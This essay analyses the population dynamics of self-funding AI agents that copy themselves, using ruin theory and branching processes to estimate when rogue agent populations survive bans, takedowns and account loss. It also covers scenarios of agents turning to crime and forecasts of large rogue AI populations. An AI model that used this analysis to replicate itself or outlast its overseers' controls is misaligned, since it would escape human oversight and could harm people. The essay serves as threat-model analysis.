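*Optimal Dividends* (Gerber and Shiu, 2004) studies a company whose capital follows a random walk and which pays out everything above a fixed barrier. The invented agent could use its starting reserve of $300 as the barrier and spend anything above that on copies. It would then be certain to go bankrupt at any margin, because it never keeps more than $300 and a long enough run of bad days will eventually come. *The Cramer Lundberg ruin model with a high dividend* (Pleischl, 2014) shows that an insurer paying dividends above a barrier is also certain to be ruined, though a high barrier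 can delay ruin for a very long time.

Let *T*(*x*) be the mean number of days left to an agent with reserve *x*. Each day that passes uses up one of them, which gives the equation

*(σ²/2)T″ + mT′ = −1, with T(0) = 0 and T′(R) = 0.*

The first boundary condition means that an agent with no money has no time left. The second means that an extra dollar at the barrier adds nothing, because the agent spends it at once. At zero margin the solution is *R*²/σ², or 400 days, where an agent that kept everything had an infinite mean. The few very lucky agents no longer build up fortunes. At positive margins the mean is

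*(σ²/2m²) × (exp(2mR/σ²) − 1 − 2mR/σ²),*

or about 660 days at $0.50, 1,200 at $1 and 5,600 at $2.

These figures assume that the agent immediately loses access to each surplus dollar, for example because it goes into a separate fund for copies. An agent could instead save in its own wallet until it had $900, then spend $600 on a copy and return to $300. The savings would protect it from bankruptcy in the meantime. At zero margin, Huseby's formula for a walk between two limits gives it a one in three chance of reaching $900 before zero. Each attempt takes 800 days on average, and the agent lasts an average of 1,200 days before bankruptcy, rather than 400. At a margin of $0.50 a day, it lasts about 3,000 days on average, rather than 660.

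An agent should keep more in reserve when its finances are less certain. In one of Avanzi and Gerber's examples, a company with an average profit of 0.5 units a period does best with a barrier of 10.9 units if its expenses are perfectly predictable, and 42.3 if they have a standard deviation of 2. However, holding more cash can reduce earnings. In E-Commerce Bench, the three models that always kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank finished sixth, tenth and eleventh in total assets. The two biggest earners kept the smallest average buffers of the 14 models that never went bankrupt.

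### Bankruptcy or account loss

So far the agent has had unlimited time in which to go bankrupt, but it may lose its account first. If accounts disappear at a constant daily rate δ, the chance that an agent still has its account on day *t* is exp(−δ*t*). Averaging this over all the days on which bankruptcy might occur gives the chance that bankruptcy comes first. Bohman's result for the distribution of ruin times turns that average into

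*chance of bankruptcy before account loss = exp(−R(m + √(m² + 2δσ²))/σ²).*

With δ at zero, this becomes the earlier formula. With δ at 0.5% and a margin of $0.50, the invented agent's chance of bankruptcy drops from 26% to 6%, because most of the bankruptcies would have happened after the agent lost its account. If the agent spends everything above $300, the chance rises to 18%, so the agent is still far more likely to lose its account than to go bankrupt.

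| Daily margin | Ever bankrupt, without account loss | Bankrupt before account loss, keeping all surplus | Bankrupt before account loss, spending surplus above $300 | Mean life in days, keeping / spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 14% | 27% | 173 / 147 |
| $0.50 | 26% | 6% | 18% | 188 / 165 |
| $1 | 7% | 2% | 10% | 195 / 179 |
| $2 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 2% | 200 / 195 |

The first column of percentages assumes that the agent keeps its surplus. The mean lives account for both causes of death. For an agent that keeps its surplus, raising the margin from zero to $2 a day adds only 27 days to its mean life. Halving the rate of account loss would add much more, raising the mean life at a margin of $0.50 a day from 188 days to 357.

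This depends on the invented agent's frequent small payments. About half the time, the agent that earns $300 roughly once a month would go bankrupt before losing its account, even with the same $0.50 margin. For agents that rely on occasional large jobs, bankruptcy is as serious a threat as bans and shutdowns.

Account loss also makes a large reserve less useful, since an agent may lose its money along with its account. The best barrier can be found with Gerber and Shiu's methods by treating the 0.5% daily risk as a discount rate on later spending. At a margin of $1, an agent trying to spend as much as possible on copies over its lifetime should keep about $156 rather than $300. It would go bankrupt more often but lose less money when its account disappeared.

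No margin or reserve protects an agent from a constant rate of account loss. At 0.5% a day, at most 16% of agents survive a year, 2.6% survive two, and about one in 9,000 survives five. At a lower rate agents last longer, but every agent still fails eventually. A group can outlast its members only by copying them. To do so, its agents must earn the replacement margin, which is the daily rate of account loss times the cost of a copy. For the invented agent this is $3 a day, more than any margin in the table.

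## Calculating whether copying outpaces losses

The invented agent lasts 200 days on average. At a margin of $3 a day, it earns $600 in that time, which is the price of one copy. A lineage whose members average one successor each is still certain to die out eventually. The mathematics behind this result began with a Victorian question about surnames.

### Surnames and the Galton–Watson process

People in the nineteenth century had various theories about why distinguished families died out. Francis Galton asked how many surnames would disappear by chance alone after a given number of generations. He imagined a nation in which every man starts with a different surname, and fixed percentages of men have no sons who reach adulthood, one such son, two, and so on up to five. *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families* (Watson and Galton, 1874) gave H. W. Watson's results on the problem.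 Their model, the Galton–Watson process, is the simplest branching process. Each member of a generation leaves a random number of successors, independently of the others and with the same probabilities.

Let *q* be the chance that a lineage with one founder eventually dies out. If the founder leaves *k* successors, all *k* of their lineages must die out too, which has a chance of *q*ᵏ. Averaging over the possible values of *k* gives

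*q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + …,*

where *p*ₖ is the chance of leaving *k* successors. Putting zero into the right-hand side gives the chance of extinction within one generation, putting that answer back in gives the chance within two, and so on. In the simplest example that Watson and Galton work through, a man is equally likely to have no sons, one or two. A third of surnames disappear in the first generation and about two thirds within five, although the number of men stays constant.

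One solution of the equation is always *q* = 1, because the chances add up to 1. Watson stopped there and concluded that every surname eventually disappears, even in a growing nation. Athreya and Ney (2011) recount the mistake in *T. E. Harris and Branching Processes*. When the average number of successors is above one, the equation has a second, smaller solution, which is the true chance of extinction. In one of Watson and Galton's examples, men average 1.25 sons. By their figures, 53% of surnames are gone after ten generations, but only 0.6% disappear in the tenth. Total losses level off at about 55%.

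A graph shows why an average of one is the dividing line. Plotted for *q* between 0 and 1, the right-hand side of the equation for *q* is a curve that bends upwards and ends at (1, 1), where its slope equals the average number of successors. The two sides of the equation are equal where the curve meets the diagonal. If the slope at (1, 1) is above 1, the curve is below the diagonal just before that point, so it must have crossed the diagonal at a smaller *q*. If the slope is 1 or less, the curve stays above the diagonal until the end, and *q* = 1 is the only solution. The one trivial exception is when every member leaves exactly one successor, so that the curve and the diagonal coincide and the lineage goes on forever. This can't happen if any agents lose their accounts before copying.

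A lineage whose members average exactly one successor each still goes extinct, even though its average size stays constant. If it starts with one member, it will also average one member at any later date, so its chance of having 1,000 or more members on that date can't exceed one in 1,000. It can't keep growing forever, and at any limited size it keeps running the risk that all its members fail before copying.

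### Births and deaths at any time

A linear birth–death process can model agents, which don't reproduce in distinct generations. Each member of the population gives birth at a constant daily rate *b* and dies at a constant daily rate *d*, regardless of its age or the population's size. *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process* (Kendall, 1948) traces the model's use for populations to William Feller in 1939 and extends it to rates that change over time.

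The condition for survival turns out to be the same. As *Some stochastic models for structured populations* (2015) explains, the next event in a member's life is a birth with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*) and its death with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*). A birth leaves two members and a death leaves none, so

*q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q².*

The solutions are 1 and *d/b*. If *b* is larger than *d*, a single founder's lineage dies out with probability *d/b*, and the lineages of *n* independent founders all die out with probability (*d/b*)ⁿ. If *b* is less than or equal to *d*, extinction is certain for any number of founders.

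In this model, members average *b/d* births over their lives, but the births are spread very unequally. An agent that keeps its account for two years may make several copies, while many others lose theirs in the first weeks and make none. This inequality raises the risk of extinction. *The Branching Process* (Xia, 2025) compares two populations that both average 1.2 successors per member. When the number of successors follows a geometric distribution, as it does in the birth–death process, a founder's lineage dies out 83% of the time. With the more even Poisson distribution, which would apply if every agent lasted exactly 200 days, it dies out 69% of the time.

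### The margin that pays for replacements

An agent with a margin of *m* dollars a day earns the price of a copy every *K/m* days, so its birth rate is about *b = m/K*. If account loss is the main cause of death, *d* is about δ, the daily rate of account loss. Births then outpace deaths when

*m > δK.*

This is the replacement margin. For the invented agent, a copy costs as much as 60 days of running and an agent lasts 200 days on average, so the margin is 60/200, or 30%, of the running cost. An agent that costs $10 a day to run must therefore take in $13 a day to replace itself. At any margin between zero and $3 a day, each agent makes money but the population shrinks. If agents lasted only 50 days on average, as rogue agents under attack might, each would have to take in $22 a day.

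We can check the $3 figure by adding up the money that enters and leaves a group. Suppose 100 agents each hold $300 and have a margin of $3 a day, so together they earn $300 a day after running costs. On average, one agent loses its account and the $300 in it every two days, which costs the group $150 a day. Setting up a replacement every two days costs another $150 a day. The $300 that the parent gives the replacement stays in the group, so it doesn't count as a loss. The two losses together equal the group's earnings. At a margin of $1, the group would earn $100 a day and lose $150 a day to account losses, even before buying any copies.

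The formula leaves out bankruptcy, but this omission makes little difference near the replacement margin. Only about 0.4% of agents that earn $3 a day and spend everything above $300 go bankrupt before they lose their account. Solving the full problem, with random income and a barrier at $300, gives a replacement margin of $2.82. This is slightly lower than the formula's because agents recovering from a bad spell hold less than $300, so they lose less money if they lose their account.

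More seriously, the formula assumes that agents can buy copies in tiny instalments. This is reasonable if they pay their surplus into a fund that survives them. But if an agent saves in its own wallet until it has $900, it loses all its savings if its account disappears at $850. Each round of saving then ends with either two agents holding $300 each or no agents. An agent therefore needs an even chance of finishing the round to average one successor. Since half of agents lose their account within 139 days, it must save $600 in that time, or $4.33 a day. Allowing for random income and bankruptcy lowers this to $4.20. Athreya and Ney credit Harris and Richard Bellman with the general theory of branching processes in which age matters, published in 1948.

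The replacement margin therefore depends a good deal on who gets the money. If surviving agents could inherit a lost agent's whole reserve, the group would only have to earn back the set-up costs, and $1.50 a day would be enough. Qu and colleagues have each copy pay part of its surplus to its developer, and a 25% share would raise the replacement margin from $3 to $4.

### A shrinking population at 50 cents a day

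At a margin of $0.50, agents average only one sixth of a copy each. A group of 77 falls to about 17 after a year and to four after two. *Extinction times for a birth-death process with weak competition* (Sagitov and Shaimerdenova, 2012) gives the formulas for when the last member dies. The mean time to extinction is 1,140 days. Half of such groups are extinct after three years, and 97% after five.

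The profit that the 77 agents spend on copies extends the group's life by only about five months. If they never made a copy, the last agent would lose its account after 985 days on average. Bankruptcy, which is no longer negligible at this margin, would shorten the group's life.

A steady supply of new agents launched by people could hide the decline. Allen's *Continuous-Time Birth and Death Processes* gives the average size of a population with this kind of immigration. If somebody launched one new agent a month, each with a margin of $0.50, their number would settle at about eight, and monthly counts alone would not show that the agents were failing to replace themselves.

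### A critical population at $3 a day

At exactly $3, births and deaths balance and the population is "critical". Extinction is certain but may be very slow. By Sagitov and Shaimerdenova's formula, the chance that *n* founders have left no living descendants by day *t* is

*[bt/(1 + bt)]ⁿ.*

With *b* at 0.5% a day, a single founder's lineage has a one in six chance of lasting 1,000 days. For 77 founders, the risk of extinction within ten years is under 2%, and half of such groups last more than 60 years. Extinction is mathematically certain eventually, although the mean time to it is infinite. That certainty has little practical meaning for a group of this size, because model prices and the rate of bans will have changed many times before the last agent dies by chance.

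It matters much more for a lone agent, and looking only at survivors can give a misleading picture of its prospects. The one lineage in six that lasts 1,000 days has six members on average, so someone who saw only these lineages would see apparent sixfold growth. Published success stories probably have some of this bias, since people are more likely to write about agents that are still running.

### A growing population and the founders it needs

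A margin of $3.60 gives 1.2 copies per agent, so births now exceed deaths, which is roughly the condition that Qu and colleagues set for a lineage to persist. A single founder's lineage still dies out 83% of the time. With ten founders, all the lineages die out 16% of the time, and it takes 17 founders to bring that risk below 5%.

| Daily margin | Copies per agent | One founder's lineage dies out | Founders for a 95% chance of survival | Time for numbers to double |
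|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.10 | 1.03 | 97% | 92 | 11 years |
| $3.30 | 1.10 | 91% | 32 | 3.8 years |
| $3.60 | 1.20 | 83% | 17 | 1.9 years |
| $4.50 | 1.50 | 67% | 8 | 9 months |
| $6.00 | 2.00 | 50% | 5 | 4.6 months |

These figures assume that agents pay into a shared fund for copies, which remains when an agent is lost. If each agent instead keeps its savings in its own wallet and loses them when it loses its account, it makes an average of 0.82 copies at $3.60 a day, and the population eventually dies out however many founders it starts with. A single founder would then need about $4.84 a day to have the same 17% chance of survival.

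Most of the extinction risk comes while the population is small. A lineage that reaches 50 agents at $3.60 has about a one in 9,000 chance of ever dying out, if conditions stay the same. But reaching 50 takes a long time at this margin. By Allen's formulas, ten founders become 14 agents after a year on average, with a standard deviation of eight, so a count after one year would be weak evidence of whether the population was growing.

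Income records would be more informative, but gathering enough of them would be slow. Only $0.60 a day separates this growing population from a critical one, in which copying just matches losses. Detecting that difference would take 2,500 agent-days of accounts, or about five months of records from 17 agents.

This uncertainty also limits how much extra founders can reduce the risk of extinction. Copies run the same code and sell similar work, so if one has a poor margin, the others probably do too. Suppose the margin is equally likely to be $2.40 or $4.80 for every copy, and a developer uses the average, $3.60. With 17 founders, the developer would calculate a risk of extinction under 5%, when it is actually 50%. Launching 1,000 founders wouldn't lower that risk, because at $2.40 the population would still eventually die out.

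### Many poor copies or a few rich ones

The copy cost is partly a choice, since the parent decides how much money to hand over. One argument in online discussions of self-copying agents is for handing over very little. A parent could give one copy one ether (a unit of cryptocurrency), enough for about 500 million tokens of model use, or split it among 100 copies. Each would then have enough for five million tokens, which may be enough to get established. If someone tricks one copy into giving up its wallet, the other 99 keep running, provided the same trick doesn't work on them.

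The argument holds for account loss. An agent holding $30,000 has an even chance of losing its account within 139 days. If 100 agents hold $300 each and lose their accounts independently, the chance that all of them lose their accounts in that time is effectively zero. Splitting the money doesn't reduce the average loss, which is 0.5% of the group's money a day, the same rate as for the single agent.

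Splitting an agent's money equally among several agents doesn't change the chance that all of it is lost to bankruptcy, as long as the agents keep their profits, avoid account loss and have independent luck. At a margin of $0.50, an agent with $300 has a 26% chance of ever going bankrupt. Three agents with $100 each have a 64% chance individually, so the chance that all three go bankrupt is 0.64³, or 26%. Under the exponential formula for ruin, the same holds for any number of equal shares.

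Splitting has drawbacks that the argument leaves out. Without income, $30,000 would keep one hypothetical agent running for 3,000 days but 100 of them for only 30. A hundred agents also need a hundred times as much paid work, which customers may not have. And each copy must cover its own expenses until its first sale. If money takes nine days to arrive, a copy that starts with $100 has only $10 left by then. To wait 85 days, as the OpenLife agent Sami did for its $5 book sale, a copy would need $850. Having 100 copies is no protection if each has too little money to reach its first sale, because they all fail for the same reason.

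The best reserve is therefore a moderate one. The table below gives the replacement margin for the invented agent when each copy costs $300 to set up and agents put everything above their starting reserve into a fund for further copies, which remains after they are gone.

| Reserve given to each copy | Copy cost | Replacement margin by the simple formula, δ*K* | Replacement margin with bankruptcy included |
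|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $350 | $1.75 | about $7.70 |
| $100 | $400 | $2.00 | $3.55 |
| $200 | $500 | $2.50 | $2.49 |
| $300 | $600 | $3.00 | $2.82 |
| $600 | $900 | $4.50 | $4.38 |

The simple formula ignores bankruptcy, so it always favors the cheapest copies. When bankruptcy is included, the replacement margin is lowest with a reserve of about $200, or 20 days of running costs. Below that, the agents' shorter lives quickly cancel the saving from cheaper copies. The $50 row is only a rough estimate because the calculation treats money as changing smoothly, but an agent with five days' money is clearly in a weak position. Above $200, a larger reserve mainly increases the money lost with each account.

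The starting reserve matters more when the margin is thin. If copies keep everything they earn, starting them with $300 instead of $100 cuts the share that go bankrupt before losing their account from 40% to 6% at a margin of $0.50 a day. The larger reserve prevents only six bankruptcies per 100 copies at $3 a day, and fewer than one at $6. Copies with a good margin soon earn a reserve of their own, but a copy that makes 50 cents a day would take more than a year to earn the missing $200. Sending out many copies with small reserves therefore works better for agents that are already doing well than for those that can't afford to give their copies more, even though the latter might be the most tempted to do it.

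Dutch AI Agency's *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we're two* (2026) describes four real coding agents that shared a wallet, which started with the equivalent of €100, and a budget of €1.50 a day, enough to last about 67 days. The group then shrank to two agents spending €1 a day in total, and in May 2026 the wallet held enough for roughly 113 days. Each remaining agent also had more to spend, 50 cents a day instead of about 38. But agents that share one wallet have the extinction risk of a single founder, however many there are. Xia makes the same point about a colony of 1,000 bees with a single reproducing queen.

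## Working out whether numbers settle at a small equilibrium

Two hypothetical groups of 77 agents could have identical accounts today and very different futures. In both, the average agent earns about $13 a day and makes the replacement margin of $3, so births match deaths. The first group is crowded, with all 77 agents sharing the $1,000 of work that customers offer each day. In the second, customers would give the agents more work, but each agent can earn at most $13 a day.

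Suppose bad luck removes 20 agents from each group. The crowded group's 57 survivors can now earn up to $17.54 each, so they buy copies faster than they lose accounts, and their number climbs back towards 77. The uncrowded group's survivors still earn $13 and their births and deaths still match, so their number drifts randomly up or down from 57 and can reach zero.

Checking whether the survivors' income rises after other agents fail would distinguish the two cases. If daily income varies as much as the invented agent's does, one day's accounts from 57 independent agents would be enough to detect a rise from $13 to $17.54. The trials of real agents so far look uncrowded. The seven models that sold nothing in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour test ran separate businesses, and removing six of them would probably not have brought the seventh a customer.

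### Fishing boats and free entry

Economists have analysed crowding among fishing boats. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced most problems of overfishing to the fact that "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent". Economic rent is income beyond what it takes to keep people and equipment in a trade. Nobody owns the fish in the open sea, so nobody can turn newcomers away. Copes (1972) explains in *Factor Rents, Sole Ownership, and the Optimum Level of Fisheries Exploitation* that free entry attracts more labour and capital whenever the marginal operator, the one with least to gain from fishing, still earns a rent. Boats arrive until the average catch just covers a boat's costs. If a storm sinks some of them, the others catch more, the rent reappears and new boats come.

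A fleet can therefore be stable even if no boat earns more than its costs, as long as those costs include replacing boats that sink. The same is true of the crowded agents, whose $3 a day is a cash profit but not an economic rent, because the group needs all of it to replace the agents it loses.

A single owner would stop adding agents earlier. If an agent could earn up to $20 a day, 50 agents could do all $1,000 of work, and their owner would keep $350 a day after paying for replacements. Independent agents would keep copying themselves until there were 77 and no profit was left. *Building integrated models in environmental and natural resource economics*, a history of Gordon's model, attributes this loss to excessive competition where ownership is unclear, and notes that the argument led governments to introduce tradable fishing quotas. A developer who controlled every copy through a shared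 wallet could impose a similar limit.

The comparison has two weak points. New boats come from outside the fleet, so a fishery can recover even after every boat has gone, while a closed population of agents has only its own savings to pay for newcomers. Fishing also reduces the stock of fish, whereas agents might or might not reduce demand. They could do so, for example, by sending so many sales emails that people stop reading them. If each extra agent reduced daily demand by $5, the $1,000 market would support 56 agents instead of 77.

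### The equilibrium number

Let *A* be the total amount that customers spend on the agents' work each day, and *w* the most that one agent can earn in a day when there is more work than it can do. With *N* agents sharing the work equally, each earns the smaller of *w* and *A/N*. Numbers stop changing when an agent's margin equals the replacement margin:

*A/N − c = δK,*

where *c* is the daily running cost. Solving for *N* gives the equilibrium,

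*N\* = A/(c + δK).*

For the invented agent, this is $1,000 ÷ ($10 + $3), or 77 agents. They spend about $770 a day on running costs and $230 on replacements, which uses up everything customers pay them.

Under the formula, halving demand halves the population. Halving the running cost to $5 raises the population to 125, while halving the rate of account loss raises it to only 87. Dividing the work unequally doesn't change the population in itself, because the group's total surplus, and so the number of copies it can buy, stays the same. But it does reduce the population if some agents earn so little that they go bankrupt.

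The equilibrium exists only if *w* is greater than *c + δK*. Otherwise an agent can't earn the replacement margin even when it has all the work it can handle. The effect of takedowns therefore depends on how much an agent can earn. If the maximum is $30 a day and platforms quadruple the rate of account loss to 2% a day, the population falls from 77 to 45 and stays there. This matches the claim by Qu and colleagues that outside control affects how common such agents are but not whether they exist. The claim is wrong if the maximum is $13.60, which gives the $3.60 margin of the growing population in the previous section, because the agents can then replace their losses only while the rate of account loss stays below 0.6% a day. As the rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, the equilibrium falls only from 77 agents to 74, and just above 0.6% it disappears, so an observer who watched only the number of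 agents would have almost no warning.

The value of *w* also determines how fast a population recovers. If 77 agents lose half their number and can earn at most $13.60, the population takes nearly 22 months to return to about 74. If they can earn up to $20, it takes about four months.

Crowding restores the number of agents only when they make up a large part of their market. Suppose the 77 agents were among 7,700 sellers who shared $100,000 a day. Each would again earn about $13, but losing 38 of them would raise everyone's income by only six cents. The market would look crowded to the agents, but their margin would stay thin at any population size they could reach.

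### Competition and subsistence pay

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in 2026 that self-sovereign agents will face strong competition for ordinary online work. He regards the cost of running a language model as the only intrinsic limit on how much they can copy themselves. He expects some agents to cover that cost by working on platforms such as Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, until they bid the price of such work down to "subsistence".

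For the invented agent, subsistence could mean $10 a day, which pays for computing, or $13, which also pays for a replacement. Classical economists such as David Ricardo used the wider sense, which included the cost of raising the next generation of workers. If self-funding agents compete only with one another, the wider sense applies. Pay might fall to $11 for a while, with 91 agents sharing $1,000. But at $11 they would lose accounts three times as fast as they made copies, so their number would fall and pay would climb back to $13. In this case, Ball's argument describes a stable population.

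But other sellers may not have to pay for replacements out of their earnings. A company whose agent loses an account can often open another at little cost, and a customer can use an AI model directly. If such competitors hold pay at $10 a day, self-funding agents have no margin even when there are few of them, and at least half of them disappear every 139 days. On platforms open to everyone, this seems the more likely result. A lasting population would need work that ordinary AI services can't or won't do.

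Ball expects agents to prefer higher-margin work when they can find it, and he names crime as one possibility. If crime cut an agent's average life to 50 days, the income it needs would rise to $22 a day, and $1,000 a day of criminal income would support 45 agents. Ball is very unsure how many such agents there will be. He can imagine a future in which operating independently is not very profitable and these agents are comparatively rare, and others in which they spread on a vast scale.

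### Why an equilibrium population still dies out

A population at equilibrium tends to recover from losses, but it can still die out. A market of $1,000 a day can't support growth beyond 100 agents, because at that number each earns only its running cost. At any size up to 100, there is a tiny chance that every agent loses its account before any makes a copy. Because that chance never goes away, the population eventually dies out. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) proves that extinction is also inevitable in the standard model of competition, in which each member's death rate rises with the size of the population.

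Such a population may stay near its equilibrium for a very long time before dying out. A **quasi-stationary distribution** describes this period. It gives the probability of each population size, provided the population still exists, and doesn't change over time. For 77 agents that can earn at most $13.60 a day, the average population is about 75, with a standard deviation of about seven.

A small equilibrium number can overstate how many agents there usually are. In a market of $100 a day, the formula gives 7.7 agents, but the average under the quasi-stationary distribution is only 5.4, and on about 9% of days a single agent is left. Below the equilibrium, each agent has at most 60 cents a day more than it needs to replace itself, so numbers tend to rise only weakly. Crowding pushes numbers down much harder, and they can never exceed ten. Méléard and Villemonais also found that numbers stayed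 mostly below the equilibrium in a simulated population where it was near nine.

The population can only die out by losing its last member, so the risk of extinction can be calculated from the share of days with one agent. The daily risk is 0.5% of about 9%, which comes to 15% a year. Méléard and Villemonais show that a population in its quasi-stationary state has an exponentially distributed time to extinction, so this risk doesn't fall as the group gets older. A group that has lasted ten years has the same 15% risk in its eleventh. Long survival is evidence that the group's market is larger or its margins better than one thought, but it doesn't itself protect the group.

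Without crowding, a few lineages last much longer than the rest at a margin of $0.50 a day, but 83% of these late survivors consist of a single agent. At exactly $3 a day, still without crowding, no quasi-stationary distribution exists because the surviving lineages keep getting larger on average and don't settle around a typical size.

### Calculating the time to extinction

The mean time to extinction is the sum of the average times the population spends at each size. Let λₙ be the rate at which a population of *n* agents gains a member, and μₙ the rate at which it loses one. For the invented agent, λₙ is *n* times the margin divided by *K*, and μₙ is *n* times 0.5% a day.

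Start with one founder. Its lineage ends with exactly one step from one agent to none. Losses from a population of one happen at rate μ₁, so the lineage must spend 1/μ₁ days at that size on average, which is 200 days. Every step up from one agent to two also needs a matching step back down before the end. The rate of steps up times the days spent at size one must therefore equal the rate of steps down times the days spent at size two, which gives λ₁/(μ₁μ₂) days at size two. Repeating the argument for each larger size gives

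*mean time to extinction = Σ (λ₁λ₂…λₙ₋₁)/(μ₁μ₂…μₙ),*

where the sum runs over every possible number of agents *n*, and the first term is 1/μ₁. Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, derive an exact result for any starting number, of which this is the simplest case.

The table applies the formula to agents that can earn at most $13.60 a day.

| Total daily demand | Equilibrium number | Mean time to extinction, starting with one agent | Mean time to extinction, starting at equilibrium |
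|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 8 | 2.6 years (about 930 days) | 7.5 years |
| $200 | 15 | 5.9 years | 26 years |
| $300 | 23 | 15 years | 80 years |
| $500 | 38 | 136 years | 800 years |
| $1,000 | 77 | 74,000 years (about 27 million days) | 440,000 years |

In the larger markets, the figures for a single founder average over very different outcomes. At $1,000 a day, about five in six lineages die out early, and the rest reach the equilibrium and last for hundreds of thousands of years on average.

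Raising daily demand tenfold, from $100 to $1,000, multiplies a single founder's mean time to extinction by about 29,000. At the upper end of the table, each extra $55 or so of daily demand doubles it. This is the usual pattern in models where chance births and deaths are the only danger. Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010) review such models in *Stochastic models of population extinction* and report that the mean time to extinction grows exponentially with the equilibrium size. Doering and colleagues find much slower growth when births don't exceed deaths even in an uncrowded population. The time then grows with the square root of the system's size if births and deaths exactly match at low numbers, and only with its logarithm if births fall short.

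An upper limit on numbers is therefore not enough to protect a population. It needs births to exceed deaths while numbers are low. Méléard and Villemonais calculate what happens when numbers can't exceed 100 but crowding has no other effect on births or deaths. If members live for 200 days on average, as the invented agents do, the mean time to extinction from the quasi-stationary state is 5.5 years when the birth rate is 10% below the death rate, 39 years when the two are equal, and about 9,400 years when the birth rate is 10% above the death rate.

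Half of all groups of 77 agents in the $1,000 market die out within about 300,000 years, compared with 60 years for uncrowded groups of 77 with a margin of exactly $3. Agents in both kinds of group earn $3 at equilibrium, but those in the $1,000 market last longer because each can earn an extra 60 cents a day when others disappear.

With eight agents, those 60 cents barely improve the odds of survival. Half of all groups of eight die out within about six years, whether they share a $100 market or earn exactly $3 without crowding. The crowded group has a small advantage when numbers fall, but its limited market keeps it from growing to a safer size. If *w* were higher, so that each agent could earn up to $20 a day, the equilibrium in the $100 market would still be eight, but the mean time to extinction would rise from 7.5 years to about 440. Estimating how long a small population will last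 therefore requires knowing what a lone agent could earn, which the earnings of eight crowded agents don't show.

Many calculations in ecology simplify the mathematics by treating the number of animals as a continuous quantity. Doering and colleagues warn that this can give very wrong extinction times. In one of their examples, a model of infection in a population of 1,000, the calculated time is too short by a factor of about ten million. The approximation works only when births barely exceed deaths. This is true for agents limited to $13.60 a day, where the error is a few per cent, but with a limit of $20 the calculated time would be hundreds of times too short in the $1,000 market.

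The figure of 440,000 years means that independent bad luck is very unlikely to kill a population of 77. For a population of eight, such luck is a serious danger even if nothing else changes. The figure is not a literal forecast, since a shared shock could end the population in a week. Ovaskainen and Meerson make a similar point about animals. Models with a stable environment imply that large populations practically never go extinct, but real ones do because other things go wrong.

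### Numbers held up by new releases

A small population can also last because people keep adding to it. In *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, Perrigo (2026) compares escaped AI systems to species that arrive in a new habitat. A species can persist where it can't replace its own losses if enough newcomers keep arriving.

Suppose the invented agent has a margin of $2.40 a day. It makes an average of 0.8 copies before it loses its account, so a closed population dies out. Now suppose somebody releases one new agent every ten days. Numbers settle where the releases make up the difference between deaths and births:

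*average number = releases per day ÷ (δ − m/K).*

The equilibrium population is 0.1 ÷ (0.005 − 0.004), or 100 agents. On an average day, the population loses 0.5 agents, makes 0.4 copies and receives 0.1 agents from outside. Four out of five new agents are therefore copies that other agents paid for. If each released agent costs the same $600 as a copy, the releases cost $60 a day. This equals the combined shortfall of 100 agents that each earn 60 cents a day less than the replacement margin.

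The number of agents varies more under this arrangement than in a crowded market. *On a flexible construction of a negative binomial model* (2018) gives the model's long-run distribution, which has a standard deviation of 22 in the example. The number also changes slowly. Starting from zero, the population reaches about 31 agents after one year and 52 after two, so for a long time it looks as if it is growing by itself. If the releases stop after the population has reached 100, it halves in about two years, and half of such populations still have at least one agent after nine years.

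The average is very sensitive to the margin when the margin is close to $3 a day. The same releases would support 24 agents at a margin of $0.50 a day, 50 at $1.80, 100 at $2.40 and 1,000 at $2.94. *A multispecies birth-death-immigration process and its diffusion approximation* (2014) shows that models of this kind have a long-run distribution only if the birth rate is below the death rate. At a margin of $3 or more it is not, so there is no steady number, and the population keeps growing until something else, such as limited demand, stops it.

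Releases can also restart a population that has its own equilibrium. Meerson and Ovaskainen (2013), in *Immigration-extinction dynamics of stochastic populations*, study how the rate of immigration affects such a population. Any steady flow prevents permanent extinction, but if the wait between newcomers is usually much longer than the isolated population would last, the place is empty most of the time.

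As a rough check, suppose someone launches a single agent about a year after each extinction. In the $100 market, where a single founder's lineage lasts 930 days on average, there would be no agents 28% of the time. In the $1,000 market, there would be no agents only about 0.1% of the time, even if each launch came a century after the extinction. Both markets would have agents most of the time, but only the $100 market would depend much on someone relaunching them.

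Meerson and Ovaskainen also find that a given number of immigrants helps a population more if they arrive separately. Ten hypothetical agents with a margin of $3.60, released together, have an 84% chance of establishing a lasting lineage. If they are released one at a time, each has a 17% chance, so the ten releases establish 1.7 lasting lineages on average. The advantage can disappear in populations that need a minimum size to grow.

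Ball says that several people, some well resourced, have told him they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they are convinced that computation can never be unsafe. People could also release such agents by accident. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* divides AI systems into a cooperative and an uncooperative pool. Its central quantities include how often the development of cooperative systems leaks uncooperative ones, how well each pool propagates itself, and how much misbehaviour people detect and correct. Once uncooperative systems exist, stopping the leaks would eventually empty their pool only if it can't replace its own losses.

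### The forecast of 100,000 rogue agents

The most specific forecast of a large population is Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a variation on the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress. In it, the first wave of rogue AIs begins in mid-2026, after a developer openly releases a sufficiently capable model. About 100,000 are running worldwide by November 2026, and about a million by early 2027. About 70% of the first 100,000 are deployed to earn money. Most of these start with funds from the people who deployed them, spend most of their income on more computing, and send some of the rest back to those people.

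The scenario therefore combines releases with copying. To grow from 1,000 to 100,000 in five months by copying alone, agents like the invented one would each need a margin of about $21 a day, twice their running cost. At 100,000, the 70,000 agents devoted to earning would need about $330 million a year from customers or victims to keep their number steady. That is small compared with global online commerce or cybercrime, so demand alone doesn't rule out the forecast. But no published trial has come close to that daily margin, and larger starting funds could make up for poor earnings only while the deployers kept paying.

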